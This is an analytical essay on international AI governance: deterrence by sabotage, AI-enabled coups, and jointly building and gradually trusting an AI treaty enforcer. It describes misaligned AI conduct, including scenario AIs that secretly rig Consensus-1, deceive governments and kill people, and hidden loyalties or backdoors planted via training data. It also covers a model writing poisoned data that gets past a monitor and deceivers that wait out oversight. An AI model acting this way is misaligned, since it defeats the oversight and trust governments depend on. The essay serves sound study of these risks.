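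*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also suggests that the laggard is the one to worry about. Participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and participants adjusted to what their opponent had just done. The experiment was a game, and governments have advisers and more to lose. Still, Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of an AI if the alternative was to fall behind. For comparison, the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the highest acceptable chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

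### Deterrence by sabotage

If a rival would rather attack than be dominated, the threat of attack might keep the peace. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that makes a bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it finishes. The rivals don't need to know whether the bid will succeed, because everyone is in danger if the state loses control of its AI, and the state can dominate them if it keeps control.

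A state would escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, such as corrupting a rival's training data or degrading a training run so subtly that the model just turns out disappointing. Next would come open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think a project can't realistically hide from all this. By their estimate, an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as a normal one and cost several hundred billion dollars, and insiders could still betray it.

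They believe this is already the situation between the AI powers, but that it has to be maintained. They recommend that governments state their thresholds clearly, put large data centres far from cities, and let rivals inspect them so that nobody bombs an ordinary chatbot service by mistake. They also suggest joint off-switches and confidential AI inspectors.

The earlier example shows how inspection and the threat of sabotage could work together. The rival who put p at 50 per cent attacked because waiting was worth only 25. Suppose that a year of inspections would reveal whether the builder meant to keep its promise, and that sabotage would still be worth 20 at the end of the year. Waiting then offers an even chance of 50 or 20, which averages 35, so the rival waits. It is generous to assume that inspections would reveal the builder's intentions.

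Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to watch each other's progress than the scheme's designers admit. A government could miss a secret project and so fail to deter it, or start a war over a project that doesn't exist. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defended the idea later that year in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. The original paper's answer to the monitoring problem is that spies can often read a company's internal messages with a single software exploit. That seems plausible for companies as they are now, but less so for a state project that expects spies.

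*Against racing to AGI* (2025) grants that deterrence would prevent a race and its harms, but warns that it would become dangerously unstable if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, because only the threat of missile strikes would remain. Hendrycks and colleagues would address this with an understanding not to fortify data centres, modelled on the 1972 treaty that limited the superpowers' missile defences until the United States left it in 2002.

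The historical evidence is mixed on whether a great power would carry out the threat. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It decided against this, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Israel did bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq could not hit back with nuclear weapons. So MAIM is probably less firmly established than its proponents believe. A builder that doubts the threat will go ahead, even though its rivals might carry it out.

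The main problem for an enforcer is that sabotage is indiscriminate. A government that sincerely wanted to build an impartial enforcer would need the same huge training runs and the same secrecy about weights as one that wanted to rule the world, so rivals would have to treat the two alike. If Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) works, it blocks every enforcer that one state builds alone.

### The people inside the building state

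A promise from the United States or China is really a promise from whoever controls the system when it is ready. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that this could be a very small group. Seizing a country today requires the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who may refuse. If AI systems replace them, that obstacle disappears.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways this might happen. A president or chief executive could openly build an AI workforce that is loyal to them personally, giving them an army and a civil service that never disobeyed. Someone could secretly make AI systems loyal to them, and those systems could pass the loyalty on to successors they helped design. Or a few people could keep the most powerful systems to themselves and use them to plan a takeover that nobody else was equipped to stop. An enforcer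 project offers all three opportunities because it needs a very capable system, secrecy and control over weapons.

Their remedies include rules against AI systems helping with coups, audits for hidden loyalties, and access for several independent bodies instead of one chain of command. These would also help a foreign rival, but the rival has little means of checking them. Suppose Beijing sees a 75 per cent chance that the American government would honour its promise, and a 75 per cent chance that this government would still control the enforcer when the time came. The combined chance is about 56 per cent, below the 60 per cent that the rival in the example needed.

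### How large the lead is now

All of this assumes that somebody can get far enough ahead. The United States leads now, but only by months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that every frontier model since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. NDTV reported that a UK AISI study found a gap of four to seven months for China's leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

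Other measures make the gap look smaller still. Stanford's AI Index described it as "effectively closed", with the best American model ahead by 2.7 per cent in March 2026, according to Business Today (2026). In October *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-run China Daily, put it at about 3 per cent and called that the lowest on record. These figures don't necessarily contradict the estimates in months, since a 3 per cent gap would amount to about seven months if the best scores rose by 5 per cent a year.

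Averages can also hide differences in the abilities that matter most to an enforcer. In July a joint American and British government study tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on hacking. The model scored 32.2 per cent, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models, according to Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Moonshot had claimed that K3 was comparable to the best American models, as Chris McGuire noted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, needed only 93 days to match the level of one proprietary American model, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), but its score of about 46 on a widely used index was still 11 to 12 points behind the leaders.

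The gap may widen again. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. But *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts three American frontier companies and dozens of strong Chinese ones. A rival that wanted to hold China back by sabotage would therefore have many targets.

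These comparisons rest on public models, and a state building an enforcer would be unlikely to release it. A seven-month lead would also matter more if AI systems came to do most AI research. If progress then ran ten times as fast, the lead would equal nearly six years of progress at today's pace. The follower would speed up too, but only after seven months in which the leader could do as it liked.

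### Whether a lead could become permanent

Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) examines a slower route to dominance that needs no attack and breaks no international norm. Economies have mostly grown at steady rates, which keeps their relative sizes the same. Once AI and robots can do all the work, output can buy more of them, which raises output further, and the growth rate itself may rise with the size of the economy. If one economy is twice as large as another and grows twice as fast, the gap widens until the larger one makes up almost all of world output.

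Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade grow together. The United States has about a quarter of world output, so the rest of the world could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to begin with. Davidson thinks the United States could plausibly reach that share through its lead in AI, and that America and its allies already have it. Cutting off trade with the rest of the world would be expensive at first, since no country can make advanced chips alone, but lasting dominance might seem worth a temporary loss.

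Davidson finds one objection most convincing, which is that other countries can copy the leader's technology. The leader has to discover each technology, while followers can imitate it, steal it or take apart a robot they have bought. Most of the world's factories and workers are also outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by helping people abroad build things. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a concerted effort to stop technology from spreading. American companies that compete for foreign customers would resist that effort. A small group that had seized the government would find it easier to stop the spread.

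Copying could also become harder when it matters most. If AI systems in a few data centres did all the research, few people would know the secrets, and a foreign intelligence service would have hardly anyone to recruit. Chinese companies now catch up within months, but this is only moderate evidence that they could still do so once AI does the research.

MAIM offers little help against this route. There is no single training run to sabotage, and a country that is merely getting rich gives its rivals no obvious moment to act. America's allies would also have reason to worry. Davidson imagines 51 people out of 100 joining together to outgrow the other 49, after which 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. A shared ideology or binding commitments might stop the process, but an ally that helped to build the enforcer would want a firmer guarantee than goodwill.

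The remaining hope is that a growing lead pushes both sides to negotiate before either wins, but they want to settle at different times. The rival's position is strongest early, while acting first is still worth 30 to it. If the lead grows until acting first is worth only 5, the rival in the example would accept a promise it thought had a one in ten chance of holding. A builder sure of its lead would therefore put off the talks. A builder that couldn't tell whether it was four months ahead or 14 would have more reason to start early and offer terms its rival could accept.

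## Building the enforcer jointly with a rival

The terms could give each rival a share in building the enforcer. In joint construction, rivals design, build and inspect one enforcer together, so neither has to believe the other's promise to submit to it later.

The best-known account is in *AI 2027*, a scenario about a race between an American AI company and a Chinese one, which a group of forecasters published in April 2025. Most of it is fiction, but a box in the appendices explains the mechanism as a serious possibility. The explanation assumes that researchers have already learned to align a superintelligence, which nobody can yet guarantee they will. If they have, *AI 2027* argues, anyone who can make such a system follow a company's rulebook can also make it follow a treaty.

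### Four steps

The parties first write the text that the enforcer will follow. *AI 2027* allows for an enforcer that pursues a compromise between both countries' interests, or one that simply obeys an agreed treaty. The treaty-bound enforcer seems safer because engineers can test whether it applies a rule such as a compute cap consistently, for instance on made-up cases in which an operator splits one training run into two to stay under it. A "compromise between American and Chinese interests" covers almost every decision a government makes, so nobody would know which test cases to write.

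Once the governments agree on a text, engineers from both countries choose the training data, the training method and the starting model, and they design the chips that will run the trained AI. An appendix to *AI 2027* describes a sealed box that holds a chip and a monitoring device, which checks that the chip's work complies with the agreement. Each country helps to design the boxes in the other's data centres, supervises their installation and sends inspectors back to look for tampering. The story also includes chips that can run only the treaty-abiding AI, so a government can't secretly load something else.

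Manufacturing these chips would be politically difficult. Nvidia designs about 90 per cent of the world's AI chips, and TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of those, according to Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, in the Center for Humane Technology interview *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them*. A change to the design would therefore spread quickly. But Chinese engineers would want to inspect the American design and the Taiwanese factory, and Washington and Taipei would both be reluctant to let them.

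Each side then inspects the other's contributions and, once the system is running, keeps checking that every data centre runs the agreed weights. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security says in the same interview that chips from Intel, AMD and Nvidia already have a protected area that can produce a signed fingerprint of the program it runs. A fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters a single weight. Egan calls the use of these features to prove things to outsiders "pretty nascent".

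Finally, the parties replace their existing AI systems with the enforcer, a batch at a time. In *AI 2027*, both countries convert on a schedule that finishes at about the same time, so neither gains by backing out. They can also convert the most important chips first.

### Consensus-1

*AI 2027* has two endings, and in both of them the United States and China adopt a joint enforcer called Consensus-1. In the darker ending, the American and Chinese superintelligences are secretly misaligned and would rather not fight each other. They propose and design a successor that is supposed to care about the flourishing of both countries. The United States and China replace their chips under international monitoring. But Consensus-1 pursues a compromise between the two AIs' own goals, and once people are in its way, it kills nearly all of them with biological weapons.

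In the other ending, the American AI serves its owners and only the Chinese one is misaligned. The two AIs write a public treaty as cover for a private one, and they design Consensus-1 to follow the private treaty despite any later orders or retraining. The Chinese AI tells Beijing only about the public treaty, while the American AI tells the White House everything. About two years later, AI systems on both sides help overthrow the Chinese government.

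Both stories go wrong when people leave the design to AI systems they can't check. The later inspections work, confirming that both countries have swapped their chips as agreed. Joint construction helps each government find out whether the other has rigged the enforcer. It doesn't verify that the enforcer is aligned, so two honest governments could still build something that neither wanted.

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from the same group, the AI Futures Project, describes the engineering in more detail. Two misaligned AIs with influence over weapons in several countries make a deal with an aligned American AI. Together they design Consensus-1 to enforce both a public treaty on AI arms control and a secret agreement that gives the misaligned pair three quarters of outer space.

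The chips that can run only Consensus-1 don't exist when the governments sign, and making enough of them takes nearly a year. Until then the governments rely on measures that inspectors can check by eye. They shut down about 90 per cent of the world's AI compute and cut the high-speed cables between the remaining chips, so nobody can train a model. They also hope undeclared chips make up less than 5 per cent of the total. AI companies ration their services, and some people fear economic collapse. The first treaty chips arrive in spring. By the end of the year Consensus-1 runs on most of the world's AI chips, and a speed limit on AI development replaces the ban.

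Neither scenario is evidence that events would go this way. The later scenario's author first tried an ending without Consensus-1, then one in which it upheld the interests of many nations, but both endings ran into problems. The author doesn't know whether those problems reflect something about the world or a lack of imagination. A colleague, Daniel Kokotajlo, found the events a bit too fast and too optimistic, though similar things often happen in the group's war games.

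In the story, the AIs are right to trust Consensus-1 because they designed it. Many of the political leaders trust it mistakenly, because they think the treaty is narrower than it is, they can't outwit the AIs, and they have few alternatives besides war. A government whose own engineers had worked on the design would be better placed to judge whether to trust it, if those engineers understood it.

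### When cheating stops paying

Replacing systems in stages is meant to deter countries from backing out. In *AI 2027*'s example, a country that defects when the replacement is 30 per cent complete would have to fight the 30 per cent of its own infrastructure that now upholds the treaty, as well as all of its rival's infrastructure.

A simple model shows how far the swap has to go. Suppose that strength adds up linearly, so two forces of 50 equal one of 100. The stronger country has strength A, its rival has strength B, and the enforcer already runs a share f of the stronger country's systems. If that country defects, it keeps (1 − f)A and faces B + fA. It gains nothing by defecting once

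(1 − f)A < B + fA, which means f > (A − B) / 2A.

If the two states' strengths are 100 and 60, the share must exceed 20 per cent, because at exactly 20 per cent the defector and the side opposing it would each have 80. If the strengths are 100 and 30, the share must exceed 35 per cent.

The weaker country can't win by defecting at any stage, so it makes sense for the stronger one to convert first. If a full swap took a year and the chips arrived at a steady rate, the stronger country would be 20 per cent converted after about 10 weeks and 35 per cent after about 18. During those weeks it could still back out and win. In the later scenario, most AI compute is shut down during this period.

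Real strength doesn't add up so neatly, and an attacker who strikes first has an advantage. If surprise multiplies the defector's strength by 1.5, the required shares go up:

| Strength of the two countries | Share needed, no surprise | Share needed, surprise worth 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 0% | 20% |
| 100 and 60 | 20% | 36% |
| 100 and 30 | 35% | 48% |

Hidden chips also raise the threshold. If the stronger country in the second row had concealed another 10 units of strength, it would have to convert 25 per cent of its declared systems instead of 20, before allowing for surprise. *AI 2027* argues that hidden data centres become riskier as the swap proceeds, because the converted systems would search for them. But the converted systems stand on the defector's territory, where soldiers could cut off their electricity before any fighting started.

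The same arithmetic suggests stopping partway. If both countries convert the same share of their strength, and that share is below half, they could together defeat an enforcer that turned on them. With strengths of 100 and 60, neither country could win by cheating if each converted between 20 and 50 per cent, and together they could still defeat the enforcer. But the enforcer might also strike first. If a surprise attack multiplies the attacker's strength by 1.5, the range shrinks to between 36 and 40 per cent, and for strengths of 100 and 30 no share meets both conditions.

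### Hidden loyalties

All this assumes that the enforcer is impartial. It could instead have a hidden loyalty, a concealed disposition to serve one party against the others. If it secretly served the weaker country, that country could call on it with a signal and would then have B + fA against (1 − f)A. The weaker country would win from the same share at which the stronger one can no longer gain by cheating. If the stronger country starts with 100 against 60, it is both bound by the treaty and exposed to a hidden loyalty once it has handed over more than 20 per cent, so stopping at 30 per cent wouldn't protect it. The stronger country therefore has more to lose from careless inspection, because its rival could have lost a war even without a treaty.

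A backdoor is one way to build a loyalty into a model. The model behaves normally until it meets a trigger, such as a particular phrase, and then does what the attacker wants. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The model is accurate, but the company can sell customers the secret of which digits to change in their applications to guarantee approval.

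"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that, for some simple training methods, no efficient test can tell a backdoored model from one trained honestly, even if the tester has the weights and the training data. The dishonest company follows the agreed method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Its models are far simpler than any enforcer would be, so it shows only what inspection can miss in principle.

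Goldwasser and colleagues also suggested a remedy that suits joint construction, because two parties can produce random numbers that neither controls. Each picks a number in secret and gives the other a sealed commitment to it, then both reveal their numbers and add them together. If the parties also prove that they ran the training correctly, neither can use this route. The proof takes considerably more computing than the training, and it helps only when everyone has agreed on the training recipe. A country with weaker engineers might agree to a recipe it doesn't fully understand.

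A rival could also tamper with the enforcer through its training data. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built what they describe as the first test models with a narrow secret loyalty. They trained three versions of the open model Qwen-2.5, with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, to encourage users towards extreme acts that would benefit one politician, but only if the user already held extreme views of that kind. Otherwise the models behaved as ordinary assistants. In new conversations that met the condition, the models showed the loyalty about 70 per cent of the time. With a different politician, they showed it in at most 1 per cent of conversations.

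Lamerton and Roger then audited the models only by talking to them. None of their five standard techniques found the loyalty when the auditor knew only that there might be one, or even when the auditor knew what activated it. When the auditor knew which politician the model served, but not what activated the loyalty, the best technique succeeded in 17 per cent of attempts. Inspectors of a joint enforcer would have a similar advantage, since a compromised enforcer would most likely be loyal to the other government, but a 17 per cent success rate is still low.

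Screening the training data worked better. An AI monitor identified the poisoned examples even when they were a small fraction of the data, although it became less precise as the fraction fell to about 3 per cent. This favours joint construction, because each party can read everything that goes into the enforcer, while an outsider who receives a finished model can't.

Data can also pass a screen and still do harm. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) told a Claude model to write training data that would misalign a small research model while getting past a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses. Claude could practise against the monitor, and given enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play. The researchers deliberately favoured the attacker, but a rival government that had helped to choose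 the screening tool could practise in the same way. Each side would therefore benefit from keeping a second screen that the other has never seen.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found a problem that is worse for a joint project. They instructed a model always to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the original model trained only on these lists never answered in German. They then added 100,000 ordinary lists that the original model had written for other users. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72 per cent of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never for other users.

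The suggested explanation is that the name and the task always occur together in the poisoned lists, so nothing in them links the German to the name in particular. The clean lists show the same task without the name, which makes the name stand out. The same effect can occur with misbehaviour. In another experiment, the rate of misaligned answers under one instruction rose from 6.7 to 15.7 per cent when the researchers mixed in clean data.

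Suppose China supplies one dataset for the enforcer and the United States supplies another. American inspectors train a test model on the Chinese data, find nothing wrong and approve the data. When the project combines the two datasets, a backdoor forms, partly because of the American data. To find it, inspectors would have to test a model trained on the exact mixture and guess the input that triggers it.

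*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives inspectors some hope. It proves that if an attacker plants a backdoor only through the labels on poisoned examples, training has to learn the rule that defines the trigger. A defender with full access to the model, and as many examples of the trigger as the attacker used, can learn the same rule by rerunning the training. A rule too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard to plant this way. But inspectors begin with no examples of the trigger, which might be a message that a government would send once, in a crisis. The proof also doesn't cover backdoors in the random numbers or in weights edited directly.

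These findings favour a strict form of joint construction. The parties would train the enforcer from scratch, since an existing American or Chinese model might already favour one side, and they would use shared random numbers and data that both can read. Rebuilding the model from the declared recipe would help to show that nobody had edited the weights afterwards, much as diverse double-compiling does for ordinary software. Rebuilding would be expensive, and the training data would remain the main place to hide something.

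### Equipment that both sides had to trust

Nuclear inspectors have faced a smaller version of this problem. An inspector wants to confirm that a sealed container holds a warhead, as its owner has declared, but the detailed measurements would reveal how to build one. A device called an information barrier therefore sits between the detector and the inspector. As the UK government describes it, the device processes the measurements and gives only a pass or a fail. The owner must be sure that it leaks nothing, and the inspector must be sure that nobody has rigged the result.

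The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such a system from 1996 to 2002 in the Trilateral Initiative. Shea explains in *The Trilateral Initiative* that Russia and the United States needed something new because the agency had designed its normal safeguards for peaceful nuclear material, and this material was classified. A 2014 conference abstract, also titled *The Trilateral Initiative*, counts 98 three-way events over the six years and reports substantial progress.

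The effort ended when politics changed in both capitals, though scientists demonstrated a prototype in 2009. In *Nuclear Disarmament*, Shea and Rockwood say the model agreement the parties drafted could still serve as a basis for new ones. The record is discouraging for joint construction, because three parties that wanted to cooperate spent six years on a device that checks a few yes-or-no properties of plutonium and then didn't use it.

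Britain and Norway began building an information barrier together in 2007, although Norway has no nuclear weapons and Britain is not allowed to reveal how to make them. They used radioactive cobalt-60 as a stand-in for plutonium, which was reasonable because physicists understand how a detector responds to radiation from either source. Rivals building an AI enforcer together would have no comparable stand-in for real power over a country.

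Their solution to rigged equipment is easier to borrow. In a 2010 exercise, according to a UK government presentation (2012), the host country supplied and operated the equipment, which protected its secrets. In return, it accepted random selection and confirmatory inspection. Suppose the host brings ten identical devices, and the inspectors choose one at random to use and take the other nine apart. A host that rigs one device gets away with it only one time in ten. If it rigs two, the inspectors always take apart at least one of them.

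The parties should be able to check treaty chips by ordering thousands and cutting some open. This fails for the model, because all copies of the weights are identical and a hidden loyalty would be in every one.

States have also accepted equipment that came entirely from the other side. Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles, American inspectors used an American X-ray scanner, CargoScan, at a Soviet missile plant. It measured the diameter of missiles leaving by rail to check that they weren't of a banned type. Fist, who describes the scanner as a joint development, says X-rays suited the job because they revealed the diameter but not more sensitive parts of the design. The Soviets could accept a foreign machine because it measured only one thing and an error would have led to a diplomatic dispute, whereas an error by an AI enforcer could disable a data centre.

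### Joint custody or a joint project

If the parties build an enforcer, someone has to keep the weights. Under joint custody, the decryption key would be split in two, so neither country could copy the model on its own and retrain it to serve itself. It would be better to require both halves for copying, changing or retiring the model, but neither for keeping it running. Otherwise, a country could stop the enforcer by withholding its half, and will do so as soon as the enforcer acts against it. Neyman's rule that the major powers may amend or retire the watchman only by agreement would work in much the same way.

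Custody takes far fewer resources than building a system together, but it begins only after training. If an American company trained the model and then locked it with two keys, any hidden loyalty would remain in the model.

A multinational project would cover the training as well. In *AI 2027*, diplomats discuss a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory, and an "Intelsat for AGI", after the consortium that ran early communications satellites. They end up doing nothing because neither government wants to look as if it is giving in, and neither is convinced that technical checks can guarantee the other's honesty.

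Intelsat is a poor precedent for cooperation between rivals. The United States held more than half of the votes at the start, and the Soviet Union stayed out and set up its own network. In the AI Futures Project scenario, Washington similarly offers its closest allies votes on a few high-stakes decisions, including any that might give America a decisive advantage, but keeps control of day-to-day development. Allies might accept this, but it is hard to see why China would.

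ITER, the fusion reactor under construction in France, is a closer match, because its members include the United States, China and Russia, and each of them makes parts of the machine. The members signed the agreement in 2006 and hoped to switch the reactor on in 2016, but they now expect to start in the 2030s. A government that feared losing to its rival within a year or two wouldn't wait that long, so the two countries would need to settle much of the design before either was close to building an enforcer alone.

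The leading country also gives up more by taking part. If American engineers teach Chinese engineers how to train the best models, the American lead of several months disappears, and China keeps the knowledge even if the project collapses. The parties could limit this loss by building the enforcer with methods that both already know. *AI 2027* argues that progress in AI research depends on compute, so a small secret data centre couldn't keep up with large monitored ones, even if the monitored ones ran less capable AI at first. If so, the enforcer could rely on having most of the chips instead of the best design. That would probably be enough against a cheat who started from nothing, but not necessarily against one who had hidden a copy of a frontier model before signing.

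## What a good record in small roles proves

Joint construction would let each government see what went into the enforcer, but neither could be sure how it would behave once it had authority. People who have to trust a stranger often start with something small, and governments could do the same with an enforcer. Under graduated delegation, it might first read power records, then judge disputed training runs, and later withhold keys, taking on each role only after a clean record in the one before. The theories behind this approach concern people and states and fit machines less well.

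### Small stakes between states

In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed what he called "an arms race in reverse". One side would announce a small conciliatory step, invite the other to match it, and take bigger risks as it responded. His rules, reprinted in the Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), required the steps to be sincere, to reach beyond disarmament into fields such as trade and science, and to continue for some time even without an immediate response.

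Something similar happened the next year, when President Kennedy announced a halt to American nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Five days later, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers. A hotline and a test ban treaty followed. Kennedy's adviser McGeorge Bundy did not hear of Osgood's theory until many years later. The exchange stalled by autumn. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni concluded that it had worked too well, because the Soviets began to propose their own steps and Washington feared losing control of the pace. Neither side's concessions limited its later options, so the episode shows that rivals can start this way but is weak evidence of their intentions.

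The economist Joel Watson showed how starting small can help identify sincere partners as well as limit the damage from cheating. When the stakes are low, a partner who would never keep a long-term agreement may cheat at once, so the partners who remain are more likely to be sincere. Watson's example is arms reduction, which countries usually agree on in phases because a state that made one large cut while its rival cheated would face disaster. In *Starting Small and Commitment*, he found that sincere partners can come to cooperate this way however pessimistic they are at first.

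The first step has to be the right size, as the political scientist Andrew Kydd showed in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). In Kydd's model, two states meet twice and choose each time whether to cooperate or defect. A benign state likes mutual cooperation best, while a hostile one would rather exploit a partner that cooperates. Neither knows which kind the other is. The stakes in the first meeting are α times those in the second.

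Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested this model in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* with specific payoffs. A benign state gets 1 if both cooperate, 2/3 if it exploits its partner, 1/3 if both defect and 0 if its partner exploits it. A hostile state gets 2/3 if both cooperate and 1 if it exploits its partner, and its other payoffs are the same. Let t be the chance that the partner is benign. By defecting in the first meeting, a hostile state gains α/3 compared with posing as benign, but it gives up the chance to exploit a trusting partner later, which is worth 2t/3. It therefore reveals itself only if α is at least 2t. When t is below a half, a benign state risks α(1 − 2t)/3 by cooperating in the first meeting and can gain 2t/3 later, so it cooperates only if α is at most 2t/(1 − 2t).

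With t at one third, the first meeting separates benign states from hostile ones if its stakes are between 67 and 200 per cent of the later ones. With t at one tenth, the range is only 20 to 25 per cent. Kydd is right that a suitable size always exists, but very suspicious governments would have to choose it from a narrow range. The suitable stakes are also substantial. If the last stage of delegation is the power to shut down another country's data centres, a system that reads power records puts far less than a fifth of that at stake.

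Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, mostly undergraduates, play the game for money. When the first round was worth a fifth of the second, fewer than 60 per cent of cooperative moves came from benign players, although roughly half of all players were benign, so a partner could learn very little from cooperation at those stakes. When the first round was worth twice the second, the share was nearly 85 per cent. Suspicion also did more harm than the model predicts. When players had only a one in three chance of meeting a benign partner, 60 to 80 per cent of benign pairs failed to cooperate later, even at intermediate stakes.

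In *Starting Small*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2016) let players in a similar two-stage game choose how to divide the stakes between the stages. The players moved towards the most profitable split, which put about a third of the total in the first stage. If the first stage is much smaller than that, good behaviour in it becomes "cheap talk".

### A cheat with no reason to hurry

Raising the stakes quickly gives a cheat a reason to wait. Hua and Watson (2022), in *Starting small in project choice*, model a manager who sets the stakes in each period and a worker who then cooperates or betrays. Betrayal ends the relationship. Suppose the stakes are α now and α′ in the next period. Cooperation pays the worker α, and betrayal pays αx, where x measures how tempting betrayal is. If future payoffs lose about 10 per cent of their value each period, the worker betrays now instead of waiting one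 more period when

αx > α + 0.905α′x.

In one of their illustrations, x ranges from about 11.5 to 30 among the cheats. A cheat with x at 30 betrays now only if the stakes will rise by less than 6.8 per cent in the next period, and a cheat with x at 11.5 only if they will rise by less than 0.9 per cent. The greediest cheats therefore reveal themselves first, and the others hold out until the stakes have almost stopped growing. The stakes take about 70 periods to grow a hundredfold at 6.8 per cent a period, and about 500 at 0.9 per cent.

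Hostile governments usually have some reason to hurry, since leaders age and lose office, and opportunities disappear. A misaligned AI may have no such reason. If it gains nothing it wants from honest service and loses nothing by waiting, the condition becomes αx > α′x. It then waits whenever it expects the stakes to rise at all, and it would learn from a published timetable for delegation how long to wait.

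A good record in small roles is better evidence about the other government than about the machine. If China let a shared monitoring system into its data centres for two years without obstructing it, Washington would learn something about China's intentions, because the monitoring would have hindered a government planning a secret training run. The system itself might have given up nothing by behaving well.

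### What a clean record shows about honest mistakes

Even a system with no hidden aims makes mistakes, and a clean record limits how frequent they can be. If a system fails with probability p on each case, and the cases are independent, its chance of n clean cases in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the 95 per cent upper bound on p, which is about 3/n. After 3,000 clean cases, the failure rate could still be 1 in 1,000. An enforcer that handled 200 cases a year at that rate would get one wrong about every five years.

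Ruling out rare disasters takes far more evidence. Strigini (2021) cites a calculation for self-driving cars by Kalra and Paddock, of the research organisation RAND. To be 95 per cent confident that the cars kill no more than about one person per 100 million miles, testers would need 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars twelve and a half years of non-stop driving.

Aviation relies on much less testing. According to *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014), flight tests before certification might number only about a thousand, while the Airbus A320 series had made over 62 million flights. At the start, regulators need confidence only in perhaps the first six months of flights, when few aircraft are flying. Those months then provide evidence for the next six, when the fleet is larger. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe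 operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) applies the same idea to self-driving cars.

Graduated delegation could use this method, but each extension of authority has to be modest. Suppose that at the start every failure rate from 0 to 1 seems equally likely. After n clean cases, the chance that the next m are also clean is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). A system with 1,000 clean cases has a 91 per cent chance of getting through the next 100, but only an even chance of getting through the next 1,000. Aircraft regulators can go further because the way engineers developed and checked the software also provides evidence that it may contain no faults, but nobody has comparable evidence about a large neural network.

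These calculations also assume that future cases will resemble past ones. A passenger flight next year will be much like one this year, but a government that wanted to break a compute cap would study the enforcer's record and look for a kind of case the AI had never handled.

### When the system may be hiding something

Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the enforcer is deceptive. Assume that an honest system never leaks one side's secrets to the other, while a deceptive one slips and does so in 1 per cent of cases. The chance that a deceptive system gets through 300 cases without a slip is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a system with this record is deceptive is

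(0.10 × 0.049) / (0.10 × 0.049 + 0.90) ≈ 0.5 per cent.

If a deceptive system never slips while the stakes are low, the 0.049 becomes 1 and the answer stays at 10 per cent, whether the record covers 300 cases or 3 million.

A government would not know which sort of deceiver it might be facing. If it considered both equally likely, 300 clean cases would lower its estimate of the chance of misalignment from 10 to about 5.5 per cent, and no clean record, however long, would bring it below about 5.3. The leader in the earlier example, who needed that chance to be below 2 per cent, would have to believe that fewer than about 18 per cent of deceptive systems are careful enough never to slip, and the record can't justify that belief.

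*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from *Superintelligence*, describes what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn. An AI cooperates while it is weak, increasingly so as it gets smarter, then strikes without warning once it is strong enough. Bostrom imagines years in which better software leads to fewer car crashes and fewer civilian deaths from military robots, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer. All their experience supports this conclusion until they apply it to the first system for which it is false.

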